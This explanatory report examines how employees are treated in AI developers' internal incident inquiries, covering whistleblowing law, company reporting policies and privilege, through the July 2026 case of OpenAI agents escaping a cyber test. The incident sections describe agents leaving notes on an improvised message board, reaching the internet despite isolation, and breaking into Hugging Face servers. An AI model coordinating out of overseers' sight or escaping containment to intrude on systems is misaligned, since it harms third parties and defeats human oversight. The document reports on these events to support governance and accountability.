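# Employees in AI developers' internal incident investigations: witnesses, subjects and whistleblowers

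## The roles employees play in an inquiry, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An internal investigation, or inquiry, is a company's own effort to find out what happened after an accident, a complaint or a suspected breach of law or policy. The company may use its own staff or hire lawyers and technical experts to run it. Banks, hospitals and airlines have held such inquiries for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hold them too, and they had several incidents to investigate in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test and broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In the following weeks, the rival developers Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios noted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging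 Face breach*.

Computers record in detail what an agent does, often including the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they record much less about the people around it. To learn why an engineer let a test continue, who had heard about an earlier warning, or who approved a restart, the company has to ask its employees.

A witness is an employee whom the company questions for what they know and does not suspect of wrongdoing. A subject is an employee whose own conduct the company is investigating. A whistleblower is a person who reports a suspected danger or breach, inside the company or to an outside body. An employee's role can change quickly.

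In a hypothetical case, an engineer named Dana runs tests of new models. On Monday she sees in the logs that a model has contacted an outside server, which the test setup should have made impossible. She reports it to the safety team, which makes her a whistleblower, though she would probably describe it as filing a ticket. On Wednesday she becomes a witness when two colleagues who are reconstructing the event ask her to go through the logs with them. Thinking it may help, she mentions that she loosened a network setting the week before to get a stalled test moving. By Friday the reviewers have concluded that the loosened setting let the model out. Dana had made the change without the second person's approval that company policy required, so she is now a subject of the investigation, and the personnel department asks to meet with her.

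She still raised the alarm on Monday, and if the law protects that report, the company is not allowed to punish her for it. It may still discipline her for the setting. If it dismisses her, the two sides will probably disagree about which was the real reason. The most damaging evidence against her is something she volunteered as a witness, when nobody had any reason to warn her.

### Technical reviews, lawyers' inquiries and leak inquiries

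How much Dana's remark harms her depends largely on the kind of inquiry she made it in. AI developers run three kinds, often at the same time and into the same facts.

A technical review is meant to find out what failed and how to prevent it from happening again. Many engineering organisations make these reviews blameless, which means they look for causes in systems and procedures and do not punish honest mistakes. Engineers who expect punishment will leave out details that the reviewers need. OpenAI set up a standing process of this kind on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, "misalignment" being the field's word for a model acting against its developers' intentions. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then examine, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI discloses cases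 that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Large investigations, mostly complex cases that involve other companies, take longer. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have fallen into this last group, according to *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026). The findings can also affect later decisions about models, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to its risk assessments.

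Lawyers who lead an inquiry have a different purpose, which is to advise the company on its legal position. They want to know whether it must notify a regulator, whether an injured party could sue, and what its employees would say under oath. They may interview the same engineers about the same logs, but their purpose affects who may later see the answers. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's outside lawyers worked alongside its technical teams, and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted the lawyers.

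A leak or misconduct inquiry is about a person. The company tries to find out who passed confidential information outside, or whether a particular employee broke some other rule. Personnel and security staff usually take part, and account activity and messages tend to matter as much as interviews. Such an inquiry can end in dismissal. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after one in October 2026, and two of them had earlier helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

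These inquiries are less separate than their labels suggest. US law does not generally stop a private company from using an answer given in a technical review in a misconduct inquiry, so a promise of blamelessness depends largely on the company's willingness to keep it. When OpenAI's research leaders defended the October dismissals, in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said they would remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". Somebody still has to decide which mistakes were made in good faith. Dana skipped a required approval to save an afternoon, and reasonable managers could disagree about whether that was a good-faith mistake.

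### Dismissal, privilege and silence

Dana's position is weaker than many people would guess because American employment is at will by default, which means either side may end a job at any time for any reason that is not unlawful. California, where the leading AI developers have their headquarters, has this rule in its Labor Code. A contract can replace the rule, and various statutes forbid dismissing someone for particular reasons, such as their race or certain reports of wrongdoing. Outside those limits, the company can dismiss Dana without proving that Dana did anything wrong. In Britain, an employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss an employee who has served a qualifying period. Most EU countries also expect employers to justify a dismissal.

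Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications made to get legal advice out of court, unless the client gives up the privilege. In an internal investigation, the client is the company. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees, not just top managers, tell the company's lawyers. It protects the conversation but not the underlying facts. If Dana tells counsel that she changed a setting, a court may be unable to get the lawyer's notes, but it can still order Dana to testify about the setting. The company, not Dana, decides whether to hand over the notes, for example to a prosecutor.

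She also cannot rely on a right to silence. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination applies only against the government. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using answers that a public employer had obtained from police officers by threatening to dismiss them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are private companies, so they may dismiss employees who refuse to answer. If employees do answer, the company can generally pass the answers on to the authorities.

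### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a widely used online repository of AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it meant to keep isolated from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest chronology.

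Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and its story appears in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees say that no extra security followed, though this rests on their word. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The two had been whistleblowers inside the company, but because they spoke to the newspaper without authorisation, they could also become subjects of a leak inquiry.

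In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents meant to work separately could leave notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board in use there as well. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

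A week later, late on 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages to the tests. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found evidence of an administrator-level compromise, opened a security incident and took the service offline. By the end of 6 July they had closed the gaps they knew about. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanied the technical report, that the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or what it implied. One team had seen the board almost six weeks earlier, and the responders of 27 June had seen it eight days earlier. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

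Within about a day the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not find out for a week. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) counts this delay among the report's main revelations. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

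The first alert that led responders to the incident came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned odd activity on OpenAI's own systems. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, but still had no reason to suspect that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. The two companies had been investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the event publicly on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". It later added that the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, was overseeing its review.

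OpenAI names no individual employee in the technical report and refers to people by function, as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" or "leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This is ordinary practice in a blameless review, and it keeps a few engineers from being publicly identified with an organisation's failure. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, rightly objected that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Readers learn that the on-call staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June, but not whether they misjudged the alert, lacked the authority to stop a test, or followed a rule that made sense for earlier and weaker models. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*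 (2026), an outside review published the same day as OpenAI's report, was mainly about the agents.

OpenAI conceded that it had missed chances to respond earlier. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should have" in the same sentence of the accompanying post. "Should have" implies that a person or procedure fell short of a standard, not just that there was an opportunity, so it would be more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. OpenAI also said that it was still separately reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the early signs.

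The restart on 7 July probably mattered more than the advice of 27 June. OpenAI approved the restart while the people leading the response lacked a fact that colleagues already had, and the intrusion came out of tests that ran afterwards. Halting one run in June would not by itself have closed the route that the agents took in July, although it might have made someone ask what the message board was for. The on-call staff of 27 June are valuable witnesses in a technical review because they know how the alert looked at the time, but in a misconduct inquiry their advice would be the conduct under investigation.

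In the week of the report, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. Messages that employees sent one another in May and June, without expecting an inquiry, may therefore become evidence.

OpenAI's remedies deal largely with who makes decisions, and it promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A later incident showed that such rules are hard to put into practice. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot service. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor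 mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system caught it after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then began revising its procedures again.

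## Receiving a safety report and deciding what to do with it

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email about poor monitoring. Email is a natural way to report a danger, but nobody has to log it or answer it by a certain date. The executives who read this warning were also judging a complaint about their own choices. A formal channel should work better, and California has required the largest developers to run one since January 2026.

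### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must run an internal channel for safety reports.

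Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a large developer to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how the investigation stands and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice permanently displayed at work or by giving them a written notice each year that they acknowledge.

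The rule's definitions narrow it considerably. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a recruiter who overhears something alarming is not covered. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

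Dana, the engineer whose test model contacted an outside server, would have trouble showing that one connection endangered 50 people. She would have a stronger argument that the company violated SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its published safety framework. If her employer promised isolated tests in that framework, a test that reached the internet may be a violation.

SB 53 sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an inquiry, and it lets the company choose who investigates. The company could write only "still under review" in its monthly updates for a year. The quarterly duty to share reports with officers and directors does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. Read literally, this exception allows the company to withhold the report from the accused executive but does not require it to. The exception also does not cover an accused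 manager below that rank, who may be the one running the reporting channel.

Some reports trigger other deadlines. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Someone who knows how these incidents are defined therefore has to read each new report long before the first monthly update is due.

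The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive requires employers with 50 or more workers to acknowledge a report within seven days, put an impartial person or department in charge of following it up, and give the reporter feedback within three months. In Britain, most private employers have no legal duty to run a reporting channel.

### OpenAI's two procedures

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading developer to publish its policy for reporting concerns. This followed a public row over agreements that, according to The Information, had required departing employees not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Under the policy (OpenAI, 2024), staff could report to a manager, the personnel department, any member of the legal team or the Integrity Line, a round-the-clock service that takes anonymous reports. Investigators handled alleged misconduct, while concerns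 about business or policy choices, including research plans and product launches, went to the team responsible for the subject. A researcher's concern that a launch was unsafe might therefore have gone to the people launching the product. The company decided whether to respond to the reporter.

The revision that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January puts "AI Safety Concerns" in a separate category, with a less formal procedure than the one for misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, decides whether someone broke a law or policy, and reports to the appropriate manager, who has a say in any discipline. Except in unusual circumstances, the reporter gets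 an update within 30 days. After some kinds of case, including retaliation, OpenAI may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

OpenAI asks employees with a safety concern to raise it first in ordinary discussion. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance then consults experts on the subject and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If it concludes that they are, it may stop there. Otherwise, it may take the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

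If Dana worked at OpenAI, her report that a model had reached an outside server would count as a safety concern. A colleague's report that Dana had deliberately skipped the second approval would count as misconduct, because OpenAI's definition includes intentional violations of its AI policies. The colleague could expect a formal investigation and news within 30 days, while Dana would wait to hear that a review was over. OpenAI's reason for the difference is that people disagree in good faith about AI safety and that such questions take a lot of context to settle. That is a fair reason not to put a colleague under investigation over a technical judgement, but it does not explain why a safety reporter should wait longer for an answer.

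The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring might have got no further through this channel, because the executives had heard the warning and chosen to keep the tests going. Compliance could have found that the right people had already made the decision, unless it thought the executives were badly informed. OpenAI's September framework for reporting misalignment adds deadlines, but it covers what models do, and the two employees were complaining about a management decision.

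The safety procedure also fits SB 53 awkwardly, since the statute requires monthly updates on an investigation and OpenAI says it is not conducting one. OpenAI may send the updates anyway. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Germany that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. It still judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations and called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. AIWI counted the two-day and 30-day promises among the main improvements, but they appear in the policy only under misconduct.

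### What the other developers publish

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. It lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous line for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding its models. The published policy covers only the anonymous line. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not released.

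Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies. The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Google's public Code of Conduct describes channels for raising concerns in general terms. Meta's code mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot access. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because it "Only applies to xAI employees", although the policies other companies publish also generally apply only to their own employees.

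| Company | Is the policy public? | Who receives a safety report | Can it be anonymous? | What the reporter hears | Future of Life Institute score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Manager, personnel, Legal or Integrity Line | Yes | Feedback at the company's discretion | Earlier version |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Compliance or Integrity Line, after ordinary discussion | Yes, with messages both ways | Notice when the review ends | 5.4 |
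| Anthropic | Only for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, with messages both ways | No deadline credited | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code | Channels in Google's code | No credit for messages both ways | Little credit for timely feedback | 5.6 |
| Meta | In part | For AI risks, a planned protocol leading to senior AI managers | Yes, under the planned protocol | No deadline credited | 4.7 |
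| xAI | No | Not public | No credit for messages both ways | No deadline credited | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Publishes yearly statistics on reports | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not graded |

The institute rated each policy on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU directive, and gave zero wherever it had no information. Because it also counted companies' survey answers, Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI even though, unlike OpenAI, it has not published its policy. Some individual scores look wrong. For example, OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its 2026 policy describes it and AIWI had already listed it as a strength of the 2024 version. The scores are a reasonable guide to what companies have put in writing, but differences of a few tenths mean nothing.

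Pressure to publish has had mixed results. AIWI began a campaign for it in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company, which AIWI would not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives publication on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

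### When the company's lawyers receive the report

Critics object most to the legal department's role. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's channels in 2024 ran through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf if a complaint turned into a dispute. AIWI called this a structural conflict of interest. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those that lead to company lawyers, who must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

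The conflict exists even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose Dana's report goes to an in-house lawyer. The lawyer has to consider what it means for the company's liability, and may advise managers about it in messages that the company can later withhold as privileged. If Dana is dismissed and sues, the department preparing the defence will have had her account, and perhaps her name, from the start. AIWI also noted that OpenAI does not rule out claiming privilege over discussions of a report.

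AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had documented involved people who first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, and AIWI puts the share at 75% among the agency's successful cases in 2021. The two percentages describe different groups, so the gap between them cannot measure how much reporting internally adds to the risk of retaliation. A company can also only retaliate against reporters it knows about, and it is more likely to know about those who came to it first.

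OpenAI's main response was to put Compliance in charge. Under its 2026 policy, the team tracks each concern, brings in experts and communicates the outcome. Employees can still go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. But OpenAI's (2026) post announcing the revision still named Legal among the teams that handle reports of possible violations, and AIWI found it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal and from executives. Three of the companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey said that their whistleblowing staff could open an investigation, even of senior management, and hire outside experts without approval.

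Companies have good reasons to show lawyers a report early. One is California's 15-day limit. Another is that the US Department of Justice offers a presumption against prosecution to companies that report their own wrongdoing as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after an internal complaint, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Debevoise also recommends outside counsel, partly to strengthen the company's claim to privilege and partly for a degree of independence. Lawyers don't need to run the reporting channel for any of this, because someone outside the legal department can take in the report and give them the facts without the employee's name.

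The same problem arises when a report concerns the person in charge. At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a protocol under which every report on AI risk would ultimately reach its governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee with a complaint about either executive would have good reason to hesitate before reporting it.

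Assessors disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate route for reports about senior executives. The institute gave it full marks for having one, while AIWI found none in the policy. Under the policy, OpenAI checks for conflicts before it assigns a misconduct report, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. But the board is not on the list of places where an employee can take a report. The institute may have relied on survey answers that employees have never seen.

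### How a reporter becomes identifiable

SB 53 requires a company to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, even if it does not know their name. Companies usually do this through an outside reporting service that gives each reporter a private mailbox for the case. Anthropic uses a service from the compliance firm NAVEX. OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify a user of its Integrity Line.

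Dana's name and network address are protected, but the content of her report can still identify her. She describes a log entry that perhaps six people could have seen, and the company's access records show that one of them opened the log on Monday morning. She may also have mentioned the server to a colleague at lunch. An investigator who then requests only that log and interviews those six people reveals to the whole team that one of them made a report.

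AI makes it easier to match anonymous information to the employees who had access to it. According to a single anonymous source, summarised in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT in February 2026 with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it looked for employees who had had access to the same information. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used such a tool on users of the Integrity Line, but someone could also compare an anonymous report with a company's records.

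The simplest safeguard for anonymous reporters is a rule against trying to identify them. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from seeking out the identity of anyone who reported anonymously through its Integrity Line. The 2026 policy does not include this rule, though OpenAI does promise to respect requests for anonymity and to share information only with those who need it. It makes a firmer written promise to employees in the EU than to those in the US, undertaking not to disclose a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it.

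Investigators can also help conceal who made the report by requesting several weeks of logs from several teams, interviewing people who could not have made it, or asking their questions as part of a routine review. Debevoise advises investigators who know the reporter's identity not to share it, both to prevent retaliation and to keep it from biasing the inquiry. The quarterly report to officers and directors needs similar care, because a director who reads Dana's own words may recognise the project. SB 53 does not settle whether a summary would be enough.

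Reporters can protect themselves by leaving out details that few people know, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. Dana could begin with a general description and add details through the mailbox once she sees how the company responds. Staying anonymous can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because the employee usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. In a team of six, Dana may be safer putting her name on the report.

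### Whether employees know and trust the channels

Nobody has yet published good figures on how many employees know about their company's reporting system. AIWI says that many learn it exists only when it is too late, but gives no number. In 2026, AIWI opened an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks whether they know how to raise a concern, what would stop them and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI has promised a report but has not yet announced results or a sample size.

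The answers will need careful reading when they arrive. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. It tries to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. People with a grievance will probably be keener to take part, and AIWI can do little about that.

AIWI found that in all six of its cases with a named whistleblower, the person had tried internal channels before going outside. It also tracked 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, and in most of those the press was the main route. A concern that a company resolved quietly would not appear in either collection, so neither can show how often internal reporting succeeds.

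The companies could supply much of the missing evidence. The Future of Life Institute's benchmark for a healthy culture includes an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the institute cites no such survey for any of the nine developers. It also gave all nine zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Among the AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to doing so, as it informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review with METR. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on covered employees' reports, but only those the office has reviewed, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

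## Choosing who runs the inquiry and what its findings may be used for

Suppose somebody reads Dana's report and concludes that the model did reach an outside server. The company must then decide who will investigate how it happened. It can choose engineers, its own lawyers, an outside law firm or a committee of the board, and the choice affects who will read what Dana says and what they can do with it.

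Engineers who run an inquiry know the systems and can start within the hour. Their write-up usually goes to many teams and has no special protection in court. Someone who sues the company can generally demand it, along with any comments employees typed into the draft.

In-house lawyers can bring the inquiry under attorney-client privilege, but they work with the managers whose decisions they may have to examine, and they may have approved the testing rules. Outside counsel is more independent, and regulators tend to give its findings more weight, although the company still chooses and pays the firm. Two lawyers would probably interview Dana, and one would take notes that she would never see.

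A board committee makes most sense when the inquiry concerns top executives, because a general counsel who reports to the chief executive cannot credibly investigate the chief executive. The committee normally hires its own law firm, which reports to the directors. Employees can then criticise an executive without that executive reading their statements first, provided the directors keep the statements confidential.

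### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI combined these approaches after the Hugging Face intrusion. Teams from across the company worked with outside counsel and reported regularly to executives. OpenAI described CrowdStrike and other experts as "retained to assist counsel".

Two bodies then reviewed the investigation and the fixes. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders inside the company, assesses models and safeguards and advises management. The Safety and Security Committee gives the board its own view. During the response, OpenAI regularly briefed the committee on the emergency controls and how much they slowed research.

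Neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board committee ran the inquiry. Two employees had criticised the leadership's approach to monitoring before the intrusion, and the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to that same leadership. The board committee is more independent, but OpenAI's account does not include what the committee asked or concluded. The outside reviewers at METR listed OpenAI's investigation process among the matters they did not examine.

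Because OpenAI was reviewing its staff's response separately, it could publish the technical report within about five weeks, while the review that posed more risk to individual employees was still open.

Forlini noticed that the published report omits the prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, one of the few parts of the episode that people wrote. OpenAI did not answer a question about it. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details" and demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

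### Why companies hire experts through lawyers

If a security firm investigates a break-in for the company directly, the other side in a lawsuit can usually obtain its report. If a lawyer hires the same firm to help with legal advice, the company can claim attorney-client privilege. It can also invoke the work-product doctrine, which shields material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The consultancy BRG, in *Investigating AI Incidents and Misconduct* (2026), therefore advises companies to involve lawyers before they define the scope of an inquiry, collect data or write down findings.

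Most inquiries have several purposes. The company wants legal advice, but it also wants to repair the fault and may need to satisfy a regulator. American courts disagree about how much of the purpose has to be legal for privilege to apply.

The more generous federal test comes from a whistleblower's lawsuit. Harry Barko, a former employee of the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), alleged fraud in its wartime work for the US government and asked for the records of KBR's internal inquiry. A trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that contracting rules obliged KBR to investigate, so it would have done so whether or not it wanted legal advice.

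The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out that order in June 2014. It held that the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the inquiry. The judges did not think KBR's claim was weaker because in-house lawyers had overseen the inquiry and non-lawyers had carried out part of it. WilmerHale, a law firm that later ran an inquiry for OpenAI, called the ruling "a major victory for corporate counsel". The trial judge again ordered KBR to give Barko the records, on other grounds, but Judge Wilkins (2015), in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, blocked that order too.

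The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is stricter. In *In re Grand Jury* (2022), a company and a law firm had withheld documents about tax work from a criminal investigation. The court held that privilege depends on *the* primary purpose of each communication, so a document written mainly for business reasons is not privileged even if legal advice was an important secondary purpose. It also refused to apply the broader work-product test to attorney-client privilege, because companies might "add layers of lawyers to every business decision" to avoid scrutiny.

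The Ninth Circuit left open whether it would adopt the D.C. test in another case. It saw merit in the reasoning and noted that KBR's case was about internal investigations. It thought the choice would matter only in close cases, such as when the legal purpose is just as significant as the business one. An inquiry into an escaped AI agent could easily be such a case, since the company needs both to stop the agent and to know whom it might owe money. *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021), a post on the blog Federal Tax Crimes, follows the dispute to the Supreme Court, which heard argument in January 2023 but dismissed the case two weeks later without deciding it.

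Neither ruling binds California's courts, where the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the intrusion. The California Supreme Court held in *D.I. Chadbourne v. Superior Court* (1964) that when an employer has several purposes in requiring a statement from an employee, the dominant one controls. Whether Bonta can read an engineer's account may therefore depend on OpenAI's dominant purpose in asking for it.

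Judges also look at what the experts did. In 2019, a data breach at the American bank Capital One exposed information about 106 million applicants, according to the National Law Review. In January of that year, the bank had signed an incident response contract with the security firm Mandiant, according to the law firm Hunton. After the breach, the bank, Mandiant and the bank's outside counsel signed a new letter that put Mandiant's work under counsel's direction.

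In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report, but not related materials, to the customers who were suing the bank. The work-product doctrine did not protect the report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one without any lawsuit. JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged* explains that, in the judge's view, the bank had "effectively transferred" an existing contract to its lawyers. A district judge upheld the decision in June in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Courts had already closely examined claims of this protection in the Dominion Dental and Premera breach cases, according to Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*.

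The retailer Target fared better in 2015. After a data breach, it had set up one team to investigate in the ordinary way and another to help its lawyers, and a federal judge in Minnesota let it withhold most of what the second team produced.

OpenAI's public statements would help both sides in a dispute over CrowdStrike's documents. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike was assisting counsel, but it also says in the same report that it engaged the firm to "validate key findings" and to help update its technology, policies and procedures, work that any hacked company needs. OpenAI could answer that it has already published a technical account and that CrowdStrike's advice to the lawyers was separate. If OpenAI had CrowdStrike under contract before July, the case would look more like Capital One's.

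Companies can promise less confidentiality in Europe. In EU competition investigations, privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. In England, legal advice privilege covers only employees the company has authorised to seek the advice, so notes of an interview with an ordinary engineer are usually protected only if the company already reasonably expects litigation and makes the notes mainly for that litigation.

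### What outsiders can still obtain

Privilege doesn't keep the names of the people involved confidential. In *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office ordered OpenAI to provide the name and contact details of every employee involved in the July intrusion or the testing that led to it. The order also covers every employee who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing, even if the complaint is unrelated to the intrusion. If OpenAI withholds a document as privileged, it must still list the author, the recipients and the subject.

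OpenAI may contest or narrow these demands, and being on such a list is not an accusation. But an engineer who emailed a manager about weak monitoring in 2025 could get a call from a state investigator. Someone who used the anonymous Integrity Line is less likely to get one, because OpenAI does not know whom to name.

A company can also lose the privilege by sharing privileged material. OpenAI promised to give its technical report to government authorities, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Arámburo and Khanna, 2026). Sharing that report doesn't affect the privilege, because it was meant for publication, but sharing interview notes would. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a party that gives privileged material to the government cannot then withhold it from everyone else. A company that gives prosecutors its interview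 notes to get credit for cooperating may therefore let private plaintiffs obtain what its employees said.

Voluntary reports can also supply the evidence for a lawsuit. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on the company's own report to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that these are company reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", and OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. To prove its claim about OpenAI's culture, the state will probably need testimony from employees.

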